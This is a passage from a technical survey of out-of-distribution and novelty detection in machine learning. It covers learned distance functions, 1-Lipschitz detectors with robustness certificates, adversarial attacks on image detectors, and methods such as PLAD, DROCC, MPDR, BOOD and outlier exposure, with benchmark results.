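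The order changes most for CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where DUO's 0.544 is barely better than chance. DiffPath's 0.887 again comes from a network trained on CelebA. DUO's weighting lowered its score on this pair, since its reconstruction error alone scored 0.697. A version of DUO that chose the layer and noise levels using examples of novel data raised the score on this pair to 0.769 and the twelve-pair average to 0.920, but the examples used for CIFAR-100 were CelebA faces.

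DiffPath's average includes the low figure for SVHN against CelebA, which conflicts with its developers' result. With their figure, the average would be 0.838, level with EigenScore's but still 0.059 below DUO's.

DUO also had the best average in three further image comparisons. With human faces as the normal data, it scored 0.999 against both animal faces and microscope images, while the next-best average was 0.826. With ImageNet as the normal data, DUO averaged 0.882 and EigenScore 0.732. On four near-OOD pairs, DUO averaged 0.835 and EigenScore 0.794, but CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was difficult for every detector, and DUO's 0.657 was the highest score. In a small study of simulated robots, DUO identified random movements almost perfectly. It was close to chance when the normal data were a robot's recorded practice runs and the novel data were runs of medium skill, which resemble part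 of the practice.

DUO takes about as long per image as DiffPath, although it uses 197 network evaluations to DiffPath's ten. Of the 197, 192 measure sensitivity, with two nudges in each of 32 directions at each of three noise levels. These can run in parallel, unlike DiffPath's ten. But DUO needs a diffusion model trained on the normal data, and the times in the table do not include that training.

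## Learning the distance to the data, and what it guarantees under attack

Reconstruction detectors move an input towards the data and measure the step. A network can also learn to output the length of that step directly. Its target is the distance from an input x to a set 𝓜, here the data manifold:

d(x, 𝓜) = min over y in 𝓜 of ‖x − y‖.

An input's distance to the data is the size of the smallest perturbation that would turn it into a data point. A small change to the input changes this distance only slightly. If a network's score has the same property, a small enough change provably cannot switch an input's classification between in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

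A detector cannot compute the distance to the manifold directly, because the manifold is unknown. It has only a finite sample from the manifold, and the distance to the nearest sample point is usually larger than the distance to the manifold itself. Suppose the training set for the circle example consists of eight evenly spaced points, including A = (1, 0). A normal point on the circle halfway between two neighboring training points is 0.39 from both, while C = (1.3, 0), which lies outside the circle, is only 0.3 from A. Distance to the nearest sample point therefore ranks the normal point as more novel than C. More data would reduce the error, but *Distance Learner* (Chetan and Kwatra, 2022) points out that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. A brute-force search also has to compare each input with the whole training set.

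### Training on points at a known distance

Chetan and Kwatra avoid the search by making artificial points whose distance from the data they roughly know in advance. Close to a training point x, a smooth manifold is almost flat. To find its orientation, they take the nearest neighbours of x and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which those neighbours vary most. If the manifold has dimension k, the first k directions run along it and form the tangent space. The remaining directions are at right angles to it and form the normal space. An artificial point is

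x′ = x + a·t + b·n,

where t and n are random directions of length 1 in the tangent and normal spaces, and a and b are random lengths up to a chosen maximum. The first step stays roughly on the manifold and the second leaves it at a right angle, so x′ is about b away from the data.

At A on the circle, the tangent is vertical and the normal is horizontal. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the artificial point is (1.1, 0.05). Its label is 0.1 and its true distance is 0.101. But an inward step of 1.5 would end at (−0.5, 0), which is 0.5 from the far side of the circle, so its label of 1.5 would be too large by 1. The steps must therefore be short, and the artificial points fill only a thin band around the data.

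The network has one output f_c per class and minimises the squared error

L = average over points and classes of (f_c(x′) − d_c)².

For the point's own class, the target d_c is b, or 0 if the point is an original training point. For every other class, the target is a fixed large number, since the true distance is unknown. The novelty score is the smallest predicted distance to any class.

Chetan and Kwatra tested the method on synthetic shapes, such as spheres and rolled-up sheets, in spaces of up to 500 dimensions. On test points from the same thin bands as the training points, the mean squared error stayed below 0.00002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.004. Farther out, they showed only two-dimensional slices, in which the predicted distance kept rising smoothly. An ordinary classifier gave points far from all the data a confidence of nearly 1, while the distance network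 marked them as OOD.

The method would be harder to apply to real data. For 50-dimensional rolled sheets, the tangent directions estimated from neighbours were too inaccurate, so Chetan and Kwatra used the exact formula for the shape, which nobody has for photographs. Their sampling also leaves gaps, because they build each normal direction n from basis vectors with random weights between 0 and 1. In a normal space of 450 dimensions, nearly all such directions lie about 30° from a single diagonal, so the artificial points around each example miss most of the directions off the manifold.

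The fixed distance to other classes causes a different problem. Chetan and Kwatra set it to 1.0 in the examples they plot. One of their datasets has two concentric spheres 0.3 apart, so with that value the output for one sphere would have to fall from 1 to 0 across the gap, a slope of more than 3. A true distance never has a slope above 1.

### Novelty along the manifold and away from it

Denouden and colleagues found that an autoencoder's decoder can produce inputs unlike any training data. These inputs lie on the decoder's surface, so distance from that surface cannot flag them. For example, if the training data cover only the right half of the unit circle but the decoder can produce the whole circle, the point (−1, 0) has distance 0.

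Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, address this problem with GPND, a score that has one part for novelty along the manifold and one for novelty away from it:

s(x) = −log p∥(x) − log p⊥(x).

Both parts start from the reconstruction of x, which is a nearby point on the decoder's surface. The decoder's derivatives there give the tangent directions and the factor by which the decoder stretches small distances along each one. The density along the manifold, p∥, is the density of the input's code among the training codes, divided by the product of the stretching factors. This is the same change of variables as in a normalizing flow. In the half-circle example, p∥ identifies (−1, 0) as novel because no training codes are near its code.

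GPND computes p⊥, the density away from the manifold, from the length r of the part of the reconstruction error perpendicular to the manifold. It looks up the density of r in a histogram of training values, then divides by the area of the sphere of radius r, assuming that noise is equally likely in every direction. For CIFAR-10, the code has 256 numbers, which leaves 3,072 − 256 = 2,816 directions away from the manifold. The area of a sphere in that many dimensions grows as r²⁸¹⁵, so doubling r adds about 1,950 nats to the score, on top of any change in the histogram value. A small reconstruction error can therefore outweigh the part of the score that measures novelty along the manifold.

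The encoder and decoder train on reconstruction error and two adversarial losses. Each adversarial loss involves a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real samples from imitations. For the codes, the loss is

L = average of log T(z₀) + average of log(1 − T(E(x))),

where z₀ is Gaussian noise, E(x) is the code of a training image and T is the discriminator's estimated probability that a code is Gaussian noise. Training adjusts T to raise this loss and the encoder to lower it, until the codes look Gaussian. The other discriminator compares decoded images with real ones. Without it, the decoder tends to produce blurred images, which puts the learned manifold in the wrong place.

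With one MNIST digit as the normal data, GPND reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.93 for a plain autoencoder, and an ablation showed that both parts of the score contribute. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC against TinyImageNet was 0.965 for resized photographs and 0.901 for cropped ones. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.959 and 0.891. Traces of resizing may again explain part of the difference. GPND doesn't limit the slope of its score, so it offers no guarantee against altered inputs.

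### A network with a slope of at most 1

We can reach the data from x by going through any other point y, so the distance d(x) from x to the data satisfies d(x) ≤ ‖x − y‖ + d(y). The same holds with x and y swapped, so d(x) and d(y) differ by at most ‖x − y‖. A function with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. More generally, a function is L-Lipschitz if its outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points.

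Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build this limit into a network. Slopes multiply from layer to layer, so a network whose layers are all 1-Lipschitz is 1-Lipschitz too. Most common activation functions already qualify. A weight matrix W qualifies if its singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions, are at most 1. One method repeatedly replaces W with

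W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which moves every singular value between 0 and 1 closer to 1. For example, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 in three rounds.

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train such a network f to separate normal data from artificial negatives that fill the rest of input space. The label y is 1 for normal data and −1 for negatives, and the loss at each point is the hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss:

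ℓ = α · max(0, m − y f(x)) − y f(x).

The first term, the hinge, has weight α and penalises any output that is not on the correct side of zero by at least the margin m. The second, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein term, rewards high outputs on normal data and low outputs on negatives. In an ordinary network, this term would push the outputs towards infinity. Here the slope limit prevents that, because the output can drop by no more than the distance from the nearest normal point to the negative. The lowest output the network can give a negative therefore indicates how far that negative is from the data.

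The margin also sets the gap between normal data and negatives. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the negatives cover everything at least 2m from the data and nothing closer, the ideal output at a negative is m − d(x). The novelty score

s(x) = m − f(x)

then equals the distance to the data. If the normal data fill a region instead of a thin surface, the score is negative inside it, which makes it a signed distance. On the circle with m = 0.05, the ideal f is 0.05 at A, −0.95 at the centre B and −0.25 at C, so the scores are 0, 1 and 0.3. All three are correct, including B, for which gradient length gave 0. The difference is that the negatives fill the inside of the circle too, so the network trains on the empty centre.

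The proof assumes that the hinge term is zero for the ideal network, which requires a large enough α. Suppose a rare kind of normal input makes up a share p of the data, and a share q of the negatives are closer to it than to other normal data. Lowering the output around these rare inputs by a small amount t raises the loss on the normal data by (1 + α)pt and reduces the loss on the negatives by qt. If q is greater than (1 + α)p, the total loss is lower when the network scores these rare but normal inputs as novel.

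### Making the negatives

The first negatives are uniform noise, which for images means random pixel values between 0 and 1. In high dimensions, such noise almost never falls near the data, where the network most needs examples. Béthune and colleagues therefore move each negative z towards the current estimate of the boundary, where f = −m. The full step is

δ = −(f(z) + m) ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖².

At C on the circle, this step has length 0.2 and ends at (1.1, 0), exactly 2m from the data. Each negative moves only a random fraction of the way, in several small steps, so the negatives cover the whole path. Training then alternates between updating the network and making new negatives. If the slope is exactly 1, a step cannot overshoot into the data.

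The method works well in two dimensions. Béthune and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the same negatives, and its steepest slope at the training points ranged from 27 to 1,421 depending on the dataset. Their own network recovered the overall shape of three-dimensional objects from 2,048 points. On 19 tables of numerical data, their network had an average rank of 7.1 among 15 methods, using the best of four margins for each table. The best method, isolation forest, averaged 4.5.

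The method works well on simple images but poorly on more complex ones. With one MNIST digit as the normal data and the others as novel, the average AUROC was 0.955, slightly above the 0.948 of Deep SVDD, a standard neural detector. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal, the average was 0.574, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD. With cats as normal and dogs as novel, the AUROC was just over 0.55. The theorem requires negatives that cover all the space around the data, and no practical number of samples can do that in thousands of dimensions.

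### Certificates

A certificate is a proven lower limit on the size of the change needed to reverse a verdict. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz detector flags x because s(x) is above its threshold λ. For any alteration δ,

s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) − ‖δ‖.

An alteration must therefore have length at least s(x) − λ to bring a flagged input's score below the threshold, and at least λ − s(x) to make the detector flag an input it accepts. If the slope limit is L instead of 1, both lengths are divided by L.

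In the circle example with a threshold of 0.1, C has a score of 0.3, so no change smaller than 0.2 can get it accepted. The bound is exact here, since moving C just over 0.2 straight towards the circle does get it accepted. The centre B stays rejected under any change smaller than 0.9, and A stays accepted under any change smaller than 0.1.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier. If its logits are L-Lipschitz as a group, Brau and colleagues give a safe radius of

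(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2 L).

The factor √2 accounts for one logit falling while the other rises. In both cases, the certificate needs only one run of the network.

For an ordinary network, the smallest valid L is unknown. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid L, but usually one so large that the certified radius is tiny. Finding the exact safe radius is NP-complete even for standard networks, so the running time of known exact methods can grow exponentially with network size. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) describes the two practical substitutes: a search that finds a harmful alteration, which gives an upper bound on the safe radius, and a certificate, which gives a lower bound.

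Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, but not that it is correct. A detector that gives every input the same score is perfectly stable, but it can't distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones. If the network wrongly gives C a score of 0.05, the certificate guarantees that C will keep passing under small changes.

*1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024), which trains similar networks on geometric shapes, notes that the slope limit prevents them from overestimating the true distance. If the score is zero on the data, then elsewhere it is at most the distance to the data. A detector with a threshold of 0.1 would then never flag an input within 0.1 of the data. But the network can still underestimate the distance and miss novel inputs.

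Béthune and colleagues extend the certificate to a whole test set. If an attacker can change every input by up to ε, the score of a normal input can rise by up to ε and that of a novel input can fall by up to ε. A pair of one normal and one novel input is therefore certain to stay in the right order only if the novel input scores more than 2ε higher. The certified AUROC is the share of pairs that meet this condition. In the earlier example, with normal scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and novel scores of 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 6, the ordinary AUROC was 13/16. With ε = 0.4, 11 of the 16 pairs meet the condition, so the certified AUROC is 11/16, or about 0.69.

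The table gives Béthune and colleagues' certified AUROCs, averaged over the ten choices of normal class. Each column heading is the Euclidean length of the largest alteration allowed.

| Normal data | None | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MNIST digit | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.575 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 0.574 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.384 | 0.225 |

These alterations are small, since a length of 0.28 corresponds to changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 1% of the brightness range. The figures are worst cases. In direct tests, the detector was much more robust than Deep SVDD to altered images, especially on CIFAR-10.

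### What the limit costs

In principle, limiting a detector's slope doesn't restrict which verdicts it can give. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that the signed distance to the boundary of any two-way classifier is 1-Lipschitz. Every accurate detector therefore has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart that gives the same verdicts away from the boundary, although its certificates may be very small.

The difficulty is finding that counterpart. A network trained without regard to margins can have certificates close to zero, so training has to balance large margins against accuracy. Fewer architectures are suitable, too. Brau and colleagues note that standard attention layers have no slope limit, and they know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks. These constraints may partly explain the CIFAR-10 figure of 0.574, but Deep SVDD differs in both training method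 and slope limit, so the comparison with it can't show how much.

Another likely cause of the failure on cats and dogs, which Béthune and colleagues acknowledge, is that straight-line distance between pixels is a poor measure of difference in meaning. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Brightening all of them by 0.05 moves the image by 2.8, and so does changing every value in a 4 × 4 patch by 0.4. The brightening is barely noticeable, but the patch change could erase an animal's eye. Even a perfect distance score would place a brighter photograph of a cat far from the training data if the data had no similarly bright ones, while a dog in the same pose and lighting as a training cat might lie close. A later section covers distances between learned features, which are meant to reflect content better.

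### Detectors without a bound

Most detectors have no useful limit on the slope of their score, and an attacker can defeat them with changes too small to see. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) considers attacks that make a novel input look normal, so that the classifier acts on it, and attacks that make a normal input look novel, so that the system ignores, for example, a real stop sign.

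The attack changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can store. The best detector tested on CIFAR-10 combined Outlier Exposure with ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score. At the usual 95% threshold, it wrongly accepted 4% of novel images before the attack and 99% after. For the plain softmax score, the AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.103, far below chance.

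Detectors are also of little use against images altered to fool the classifier instead of the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detectors Chen and colleagues studied flagged only 4% to 13% of these images, compared with 5% of unaltered normal images. Chen and colleagues consider this correct, because a slightly altered photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog.

Robust training reduces the damage by training on altered inputs. ALOE, the method of Chen and colleagues, searches for the most harmful small alteration of each training image. It trains the classifier to label altered normal images correctly, and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for altered outliers from an auxiliary set. Against alterations of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, ALOE reached an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.251 for Outlier Exposure. Robust training on normal images alone reached 0.667, so including the altered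 outliers improved detection.

The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100, where ALOE reached 0.612. ALOE also lowered the AUROC on unaltered images there, from 0.877 with Outlier Exposure to 0.837. Even on CIFAR-10, it accepted 54% of altered novel images at the 95% threshold.

Unlike a slope limit, robust training gives no guarantee. Brau and colleagues explain that the search for the most harmful alteration is approximate, so training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. They add that many defences worked against known attacks but later failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

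More recent work on robust training tests against several attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines robust training with a method that favours weights around which the training loss changes little. It reports averages over five attacks and one condition without an attack. This is a broader test than using a single attack, but an average can hide a weakness to one attack, which is enough for an attacker to exploit.

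Post-hoc detectors remain fragile. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* tested several of them in 2026 and proposed a defence called ROSS, which needs no retraining. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of an input and takes the median. If the input already looks normal and its scores vary little, ROSS raises its confidence in that input. The table shows average AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and the fractions give the largest change to any pixel value. fDBD is a score based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and a later section explains PRO.

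| Detector | Normal made to look novel, 2/255 | Novel made to look normal, 2/255 | Normal made to look novel, 8/255 | Novel made to look normal, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| ODIN | 0.691 | 0.526 | 0.248 | 0.056 |
| fDBD | 0.762 | 0.695 | 0.355 | 0.179 |
| PRO with fDBD | 0.827 | 0.749 | 0.541 | 0.196 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.591 | 0.588 |

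At an attack size of 8/255, PRO helps much more against attacks in one direction than in the other, because it lowers every input's confidence before scoring it. ROSS protects about equally in both directions, but at this size it is only slightly better than chance, and all versions of it fall below 0.5 when CIFAR-100 is the normal data. Adding more noise makes ROSS more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

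Even these figures for ROSS may be optimistic, because the alterations in the main tests targeted the underlying score, such as fDBD, rather than the smoothed score that ROSS computes from it. An attacker who knew about the smoothing might do more damage.

Certificates of the size reported so far would not cover these alterations either. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about six times the largest distance in Béthune and colleagues' table. Their certified AUROC for CIFAR-10 had fallen to 0.225 at that largest distance.

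## Training on the smallest changes that make normal data abnormal

Béthune and colleagues trained their 1-Lipschitz detector, with the hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, on artificial negatives meant to fill the space around the data. For images, no practical number of negatives can fill that space. Another approach needs fewer negatives because it makes them only where the boundary should run, just outside the normal data, and trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from that data. On the circle with a tolerance of 0.1, the ideal negatives made from A = (1, 0) are just beyond (1.1, 0) and just short of (0.9, 0). With real data, nobody knows the tolerance or the shape, so a method also has to learn how far to move each point and in which direction.

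### PLAD: two networks, one loss

Cai and Fan (2022), in *Perturbation Learning Based Anomaly Detection*, introduced PLAD, which trains two networks together. The perturbator takes a normal input x and returns two lists of numbers, α and β, each as long as x. They turn x into an artificial anomaly:

x̃ = x ⊙ α + β,

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If α is all ones and β is all zeros, x stays the same. The second network is a classifier f with an output between 0 and 1, and its target is 0 for normal inputs and 1 for perturbed ones. Both networks minimise

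L = (1/n) Σ [ ℓ(0, f(xᵢ)) + ℓ(1, f(x̃ᵢ)) + λ(‖αᵢ − 1‖² + ‖βᵢ‖²) ],

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The first two terms fall as the classifier separates normal inputs from perturbed ones, which favours large changes. The penalty pulls α towards 1 and β towards 0, which favours small ones. Since both networks lower the same loss, training avoids the instability of methods in which one network raises a loss that another lowers.

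The novelty score of a new input is the classifier's output, s(x) = f(x). The perturbator is used only during training. The size of its perturbation isn't used as the score because it has only learned to make small changes to normal inputs, and might well make an equally small change to a novel one.

In a variational version, the perturbator works like a VAE. Its encoder turns x into the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and its decoder turns a random draw from that Gaussian into α and β, so one training input can produce many anomalies. The loss gains a KL term that keeps the Gaussian close to a standard one, and the penalty becomes the negative log-probability of the values α = 1 and β = 0, still weighted by λ. This version raised the average AUROC from 0.723 to 0.751 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.921 to 0.935 on Fashion-MNIST.

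### Thin circles and filled discs

Cai and Fan rejected a simpler penalty, the squared distance ‖x − x̃‖², because it fails when the data fill a ball or a cube. It would work well on the thin circle, where every training point has to move just over 0.1 to leave the data, so a single λ suits them all. In a filled disc of radius 1 with the same tolerance, a point on the rim still has to move 0.1, but the centre has to move 1.1, which makes the penalty 121 times as large. If λ is large enough to keep the rim's anomalies close, it also keeps the central points inside the disc, and the classifier learns to label normal locations as abnormal. If λ is smaller, the rim's anomalies move further out and the boundary becomes loose.

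PLAD is supposed to solve this because α and β depend on x, but its penalty is still close to a squared distance. To move a coordinate with value x_j by δ_j, the cheapest mix of α and β costs

δ_j² / (1 + x_j²).

For values between −1 and 1, this is between half and all of the squared distance. It makes the problem in the disc slightly worse, because it reduces the penalty at the rim but not at the centre, where the penalty is now 242 times as large as at the rim. Any advantage over the simpler penalty must come from using a network to generate the changes.

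In the same formula, λ limits how much the perturbator can change the data. If it changed nothing, the classifier's best option would be to output 0.5 every time, giving a loss of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. The best solution's loss is no higher than this, so its average penalty is at most 1.39/λ. For values between −1 and 1, this limits the root-mean-square length of the change to about 0.74 when λ = 5 and 0.24 when λ = 50. A barely noticeable brightening moves a CIFAR-10 image by 2.8, so PLAD's anomalies should look just like the originals. The classifier has to generalise from these tiny changes to entirely different objects.

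In Cai and Fan's tests, removing the perturbator reduced performance the most. Raising λ usually improved performance up to a point and then reduced it. The best range was 1 to 5 for the car and deer classes, and 5 to 20 for the bird and ship classes.

The circle also shows a weakness in the shared loss. The perturbator could move every training point outwards, and the classifier would then only need a threshold on the distance from the centre. The loss penalises inward and outward moves equally, but it doesn't require anomalies on both sides of the circle. A detector trained only on outward moves would accept B, the empty centre, as normal.

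### One-class results

In a one-class test, one class of a dataset is normal and the others are novel. The table gives Cai and Fan's results, averaged over the ten choices of normal class for the image datasets. Results for Thyroid and Arrhythmia, which are tabular medical datasets, are F1-scores, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of anomalies caught.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | Fashion-MNIST (AUROC) | Thyroid (F1) | Arrhythmia (F1) |
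|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.535 | 0.881 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| One-class SVM | 0.647 | 0.870 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.648 | 0.847 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Best other method | 0.743 | 0.928 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| PLAD | 0.751 | 0.935 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The one-class SVM separates the normal data from the origin after a fixed transformation, and Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data into a small sphere. PLAD clearly beats both, as well as the autoencoders (one for images and another for tables). Its lead over the best other method is small on the two image datasets and larger on Arrhythmia, which has only 452 samples. On Thyroid, two other methods score 0.768, slightly above PLAD's 0.766. On CIFAR-10, PLAD does much better than Béthune and colleagues' detector, but PLAD has no certificates.

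Cai and Fan also tried a harder task, in which the normal data came from all ten classes and each anomaly was the pixel average of two images. PLAD scored 0.727 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.636 for Deep SVDD.

These figures are from 2022, and none of the methods used pretrained features. Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, moved the idea to the features of a large pretrained network. They found that PLAD's multiplication and addition work poorly there. Their method, PLUME, uses a linear map close to the identity instead:

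x̃ = (I + αβᵀ)x = x + α(βᵀx).

They report better results than comparable methods, including on data where objects appear at any angle. Many of the strongest one-class detectors use rotated photographs as artificial anomalies. That works on standard benchmarks because people rarely photograph animals or cars upside down, but it would fail on images of objects such as spacecraft, which can appear at any angle.

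### DROCC: searching a shell

Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *DROCC*, search for each anomaly instead of training a network to produce it. Around each training point xᵢ they define a shell of points x̃ with

r ≤ ‖x̃ − xᵢ‖ ≤ γr,

and the classifier minimises

L = λ‖θ‖² + Σ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), normal) + μ max ℓ(f(x̃), abnormal) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and the maximum runs over the shell. The maximum is at the point that the classifier most confidently takes for normal. To find it, DROCC starts from a random offset, takes several gradient steps that raise the loss, and rescales the offset after each step to keep it inside the shell. It then trains the classifier to call the resulting point abnormal.

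This search would correct a one-sided boundary on the circle. If the classifier accepted points just inside the circle, the search around A would find them. But with r = 0.1 and γ = 2, the shell around A also contains normal points, such as (0.99, 0.15), and a good classifier is most confident about those. Goyal and colleagues' original definition excluded everything within r of any training point, but they dropped that condition because it was slow to check. They report that the search does not reach normal points in practice, and they give the anomalies a lower weight as a safeguard.

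The changes are also not very small. The best r was around √d/2 for standardised inputs with d values, or about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image. Goyal and colleagues estimate that this is half the distance between two random points. Irrelevant coordinates cause problems because they force r to grow. When Goyal and colleagues added eight coordinates of noise to points on a two-dimensional sine wave, DROCC no longer learned the right boundary.

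DROCC averaged about 0.742 on CIFAR-10 in its original one-class tests. Cai and Fan got 0.699 when they ran the published code, so PLAD leads by 0.052 using their figure and by about 0.009 using the original. The two sets of results differ much more on Arrhythmia, where DROCC's F1-score was 0.69 in the original tests and 0.32 in the rerun. On Thyroid, DROCC's original F1-score of 0.78 is slightly higher than PLAD's.

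DROCC does not depend on images having a standard orientation. Goyal and colleagues compared it with GEOM, which trains a network to recognise how an image has been transformed. With deer as the normal class, GEOM's AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.657 when they flipped and slightly rotated the data, while DROCC's fell only from 0.736 to 0.711.

### MPDR: negatives along the manifold

PLAD and DROCC push points off the data manifold, but an input can also be novel while lying on the surface that an autoencoder has learned. *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (Yoon, Noh and colleagues, 2023) generates negative examples along that surface and uses them to train an energy-based model. This model is a network that assigns each input x an energy E(x), which defines a density proportional to exp(−E(x)) and serves as the novelty score.

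Ordinary maximum-likelihood training lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model. Drawing these samples takes a long random walk that follows the energy downhill with added noise, and in thousands of dimensions the walk can't cover the space. Yoon and colleagues' method, MPDR, keeps the walk short by starting it near a training example. Each training step has four parts:

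1. Encode a normal input x with a fixed, already trained autoencoder, and add Gaussian noise of size σ to the code to get z̃.
2. Starting from z̃, take a few noisy downhill steps among the codes, then decode the result into an input.
3. From that input, take more noisy downhill steps in input space to reach a negative x⁻.
4. Update the network to lower E(x) and raise E(x⁻).

The walks move toward lower values of E(x) + ‖z̃ − e(x)‖²/(2σ²), where e is the encoder and the second term keeps e(x) near the noisy code z̃. A negative may turn out to be normal, but this does less harm than in DROCC because the real data keep lowering the energy in normal regions while the negatives raise it. The two effects balance when the negatives are distributed like the data.

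In the earlier half-circle example, the decoder can also produce points in the empty left half. MPDR's noise moves points from the ends of the right half into the left half, and training raises the energy there.

Yoon and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the method recovers the true density whatever autoencoder it uses. The version they trained departs from the theory because they multiply the second term by 0.0001 and penalise large energies to keep training stable. In practice, the choice of autoencoder also affects detection. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.827 with a code of 32 numbers and 0.989 with 128. Three autoencoders together gave 0.981 against SVHN and 0.635 against CIFAR-100. The diffusion detector DUO has since reached 0.986 against SVHN and 0.876 against CIFAR-100.

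MPDR also works on data other than images. Across 47 tabular datasets, its average rank was 4.4 among 14 methods, ahead of isolation forest at 5.3.

### BOOD: across a class boundary and back to an image

The change that crosses a class boundary can also supply training anomalies. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, first train an image encoder whose features match the text embeddings of the class names, so that the image generator Stable Diffusion can turn features into pictures. They then move each feature z in small steps that raise the classifier's loss for its class y:

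z ← z + 0.015 · sign(∇ℓ(f(z), y)).

BOOD measures a feature's distance to the decision boundary by the number of steps it takes before the predicted class changes. It keeps the 5% of features with the fewest steps, moves them two steps past the boundary, and generates 1,000 images per class from the resulting features. The final network trains on the usual classification loss plus a term for telling real images from generated ones.

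With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the average FPR95 over five test sets was 10.7%, compared with 40.3% for DreamOOD, an earlier method that generates images from low-probability features. On ImageNet-100 the improvement was much smaller, from 38.8% to 35.4%. The five CIFAR-100 test sets contain house numbers, scenes and textures, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method detects near-OOD inputs.

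An input can cross a class boundary and still be normal. With the left–right classifier on the circle, the training points closest to the boundary are at the top and bottom. Pushing one of them across moves it to the other class's half of the circle, where it is still normal. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that too many extra steps can move a feature into a region of normal data. In an ablation, they generated images from the boundary features without pushing them across. Training with these normal-looking negatives gave an AUROC of 0.078, which means the detector usually ranked normal inputs as more abnormal than abnormal ones. Pushing randomly chosen features across gave an FPR95 of 44.3%, so choosing features near the boundary matters as well.

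### Outlier exposure

Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of other people's images, so BOOD already borrows knowledge of what lies outside the normal data. Outlier exposure borrows the outliers directly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train on an auxiliary dataset of outliers, in the hope that the detector will generalise to anomalies it has not seen. For a classifier with K classes, the loss is

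L = average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′),

where x is a normal input with label y and x′ is an outlier. The second term is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With three classes, an outlier with logits of 4, 1 and 0 adds 2.40 to it, one with logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 adds 1.18, and the minimum is log 3 ≈ 1.10. The score can remain the negative of the largest softmax probability.

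*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains that the second term can take other forms, so outlier exposure also works for density models and without labels. An alternative is to add a class for outliers, which *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* treats as a kind of upper bound on performance when the novel inputs are known in advance.

Two refinements from 2026 change what the network learns from the outliers. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that spreading the target probability evenly across classes erases useful information, such as a school bus resembling a truck more than a cat. AOE instead uses the network's own prediction as the target for an outlier, softened by dividing the logits by a learned temperature T between 1 and 10. With T = 4, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a target of 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20.

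The theory doesn't prove that this is better, because it compares upper bounds on the gap between the groups instead of the gaps themselves. An ablation also casts some doubt on the explanation. On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 54.8% with uniform targets to 46.1% with AOE, but it also fell to 50.2% with random soft targets, which contain no information about buses and trucks. However, results varied by several points between runs.

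Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the outliers to shape the features. Their method, RecOE, learns one low-dimensional subspace for normal features and another for outlier features. Let e_in(x) and e_out(x) be the squared errors after projecting the features of x onto each. Training lowers each group's error in its own subspace, raises its error in the other one to at least a margin m, and penalises directions that the subspaces share. The score is

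s(x) = e_in(x) − e_out(x).

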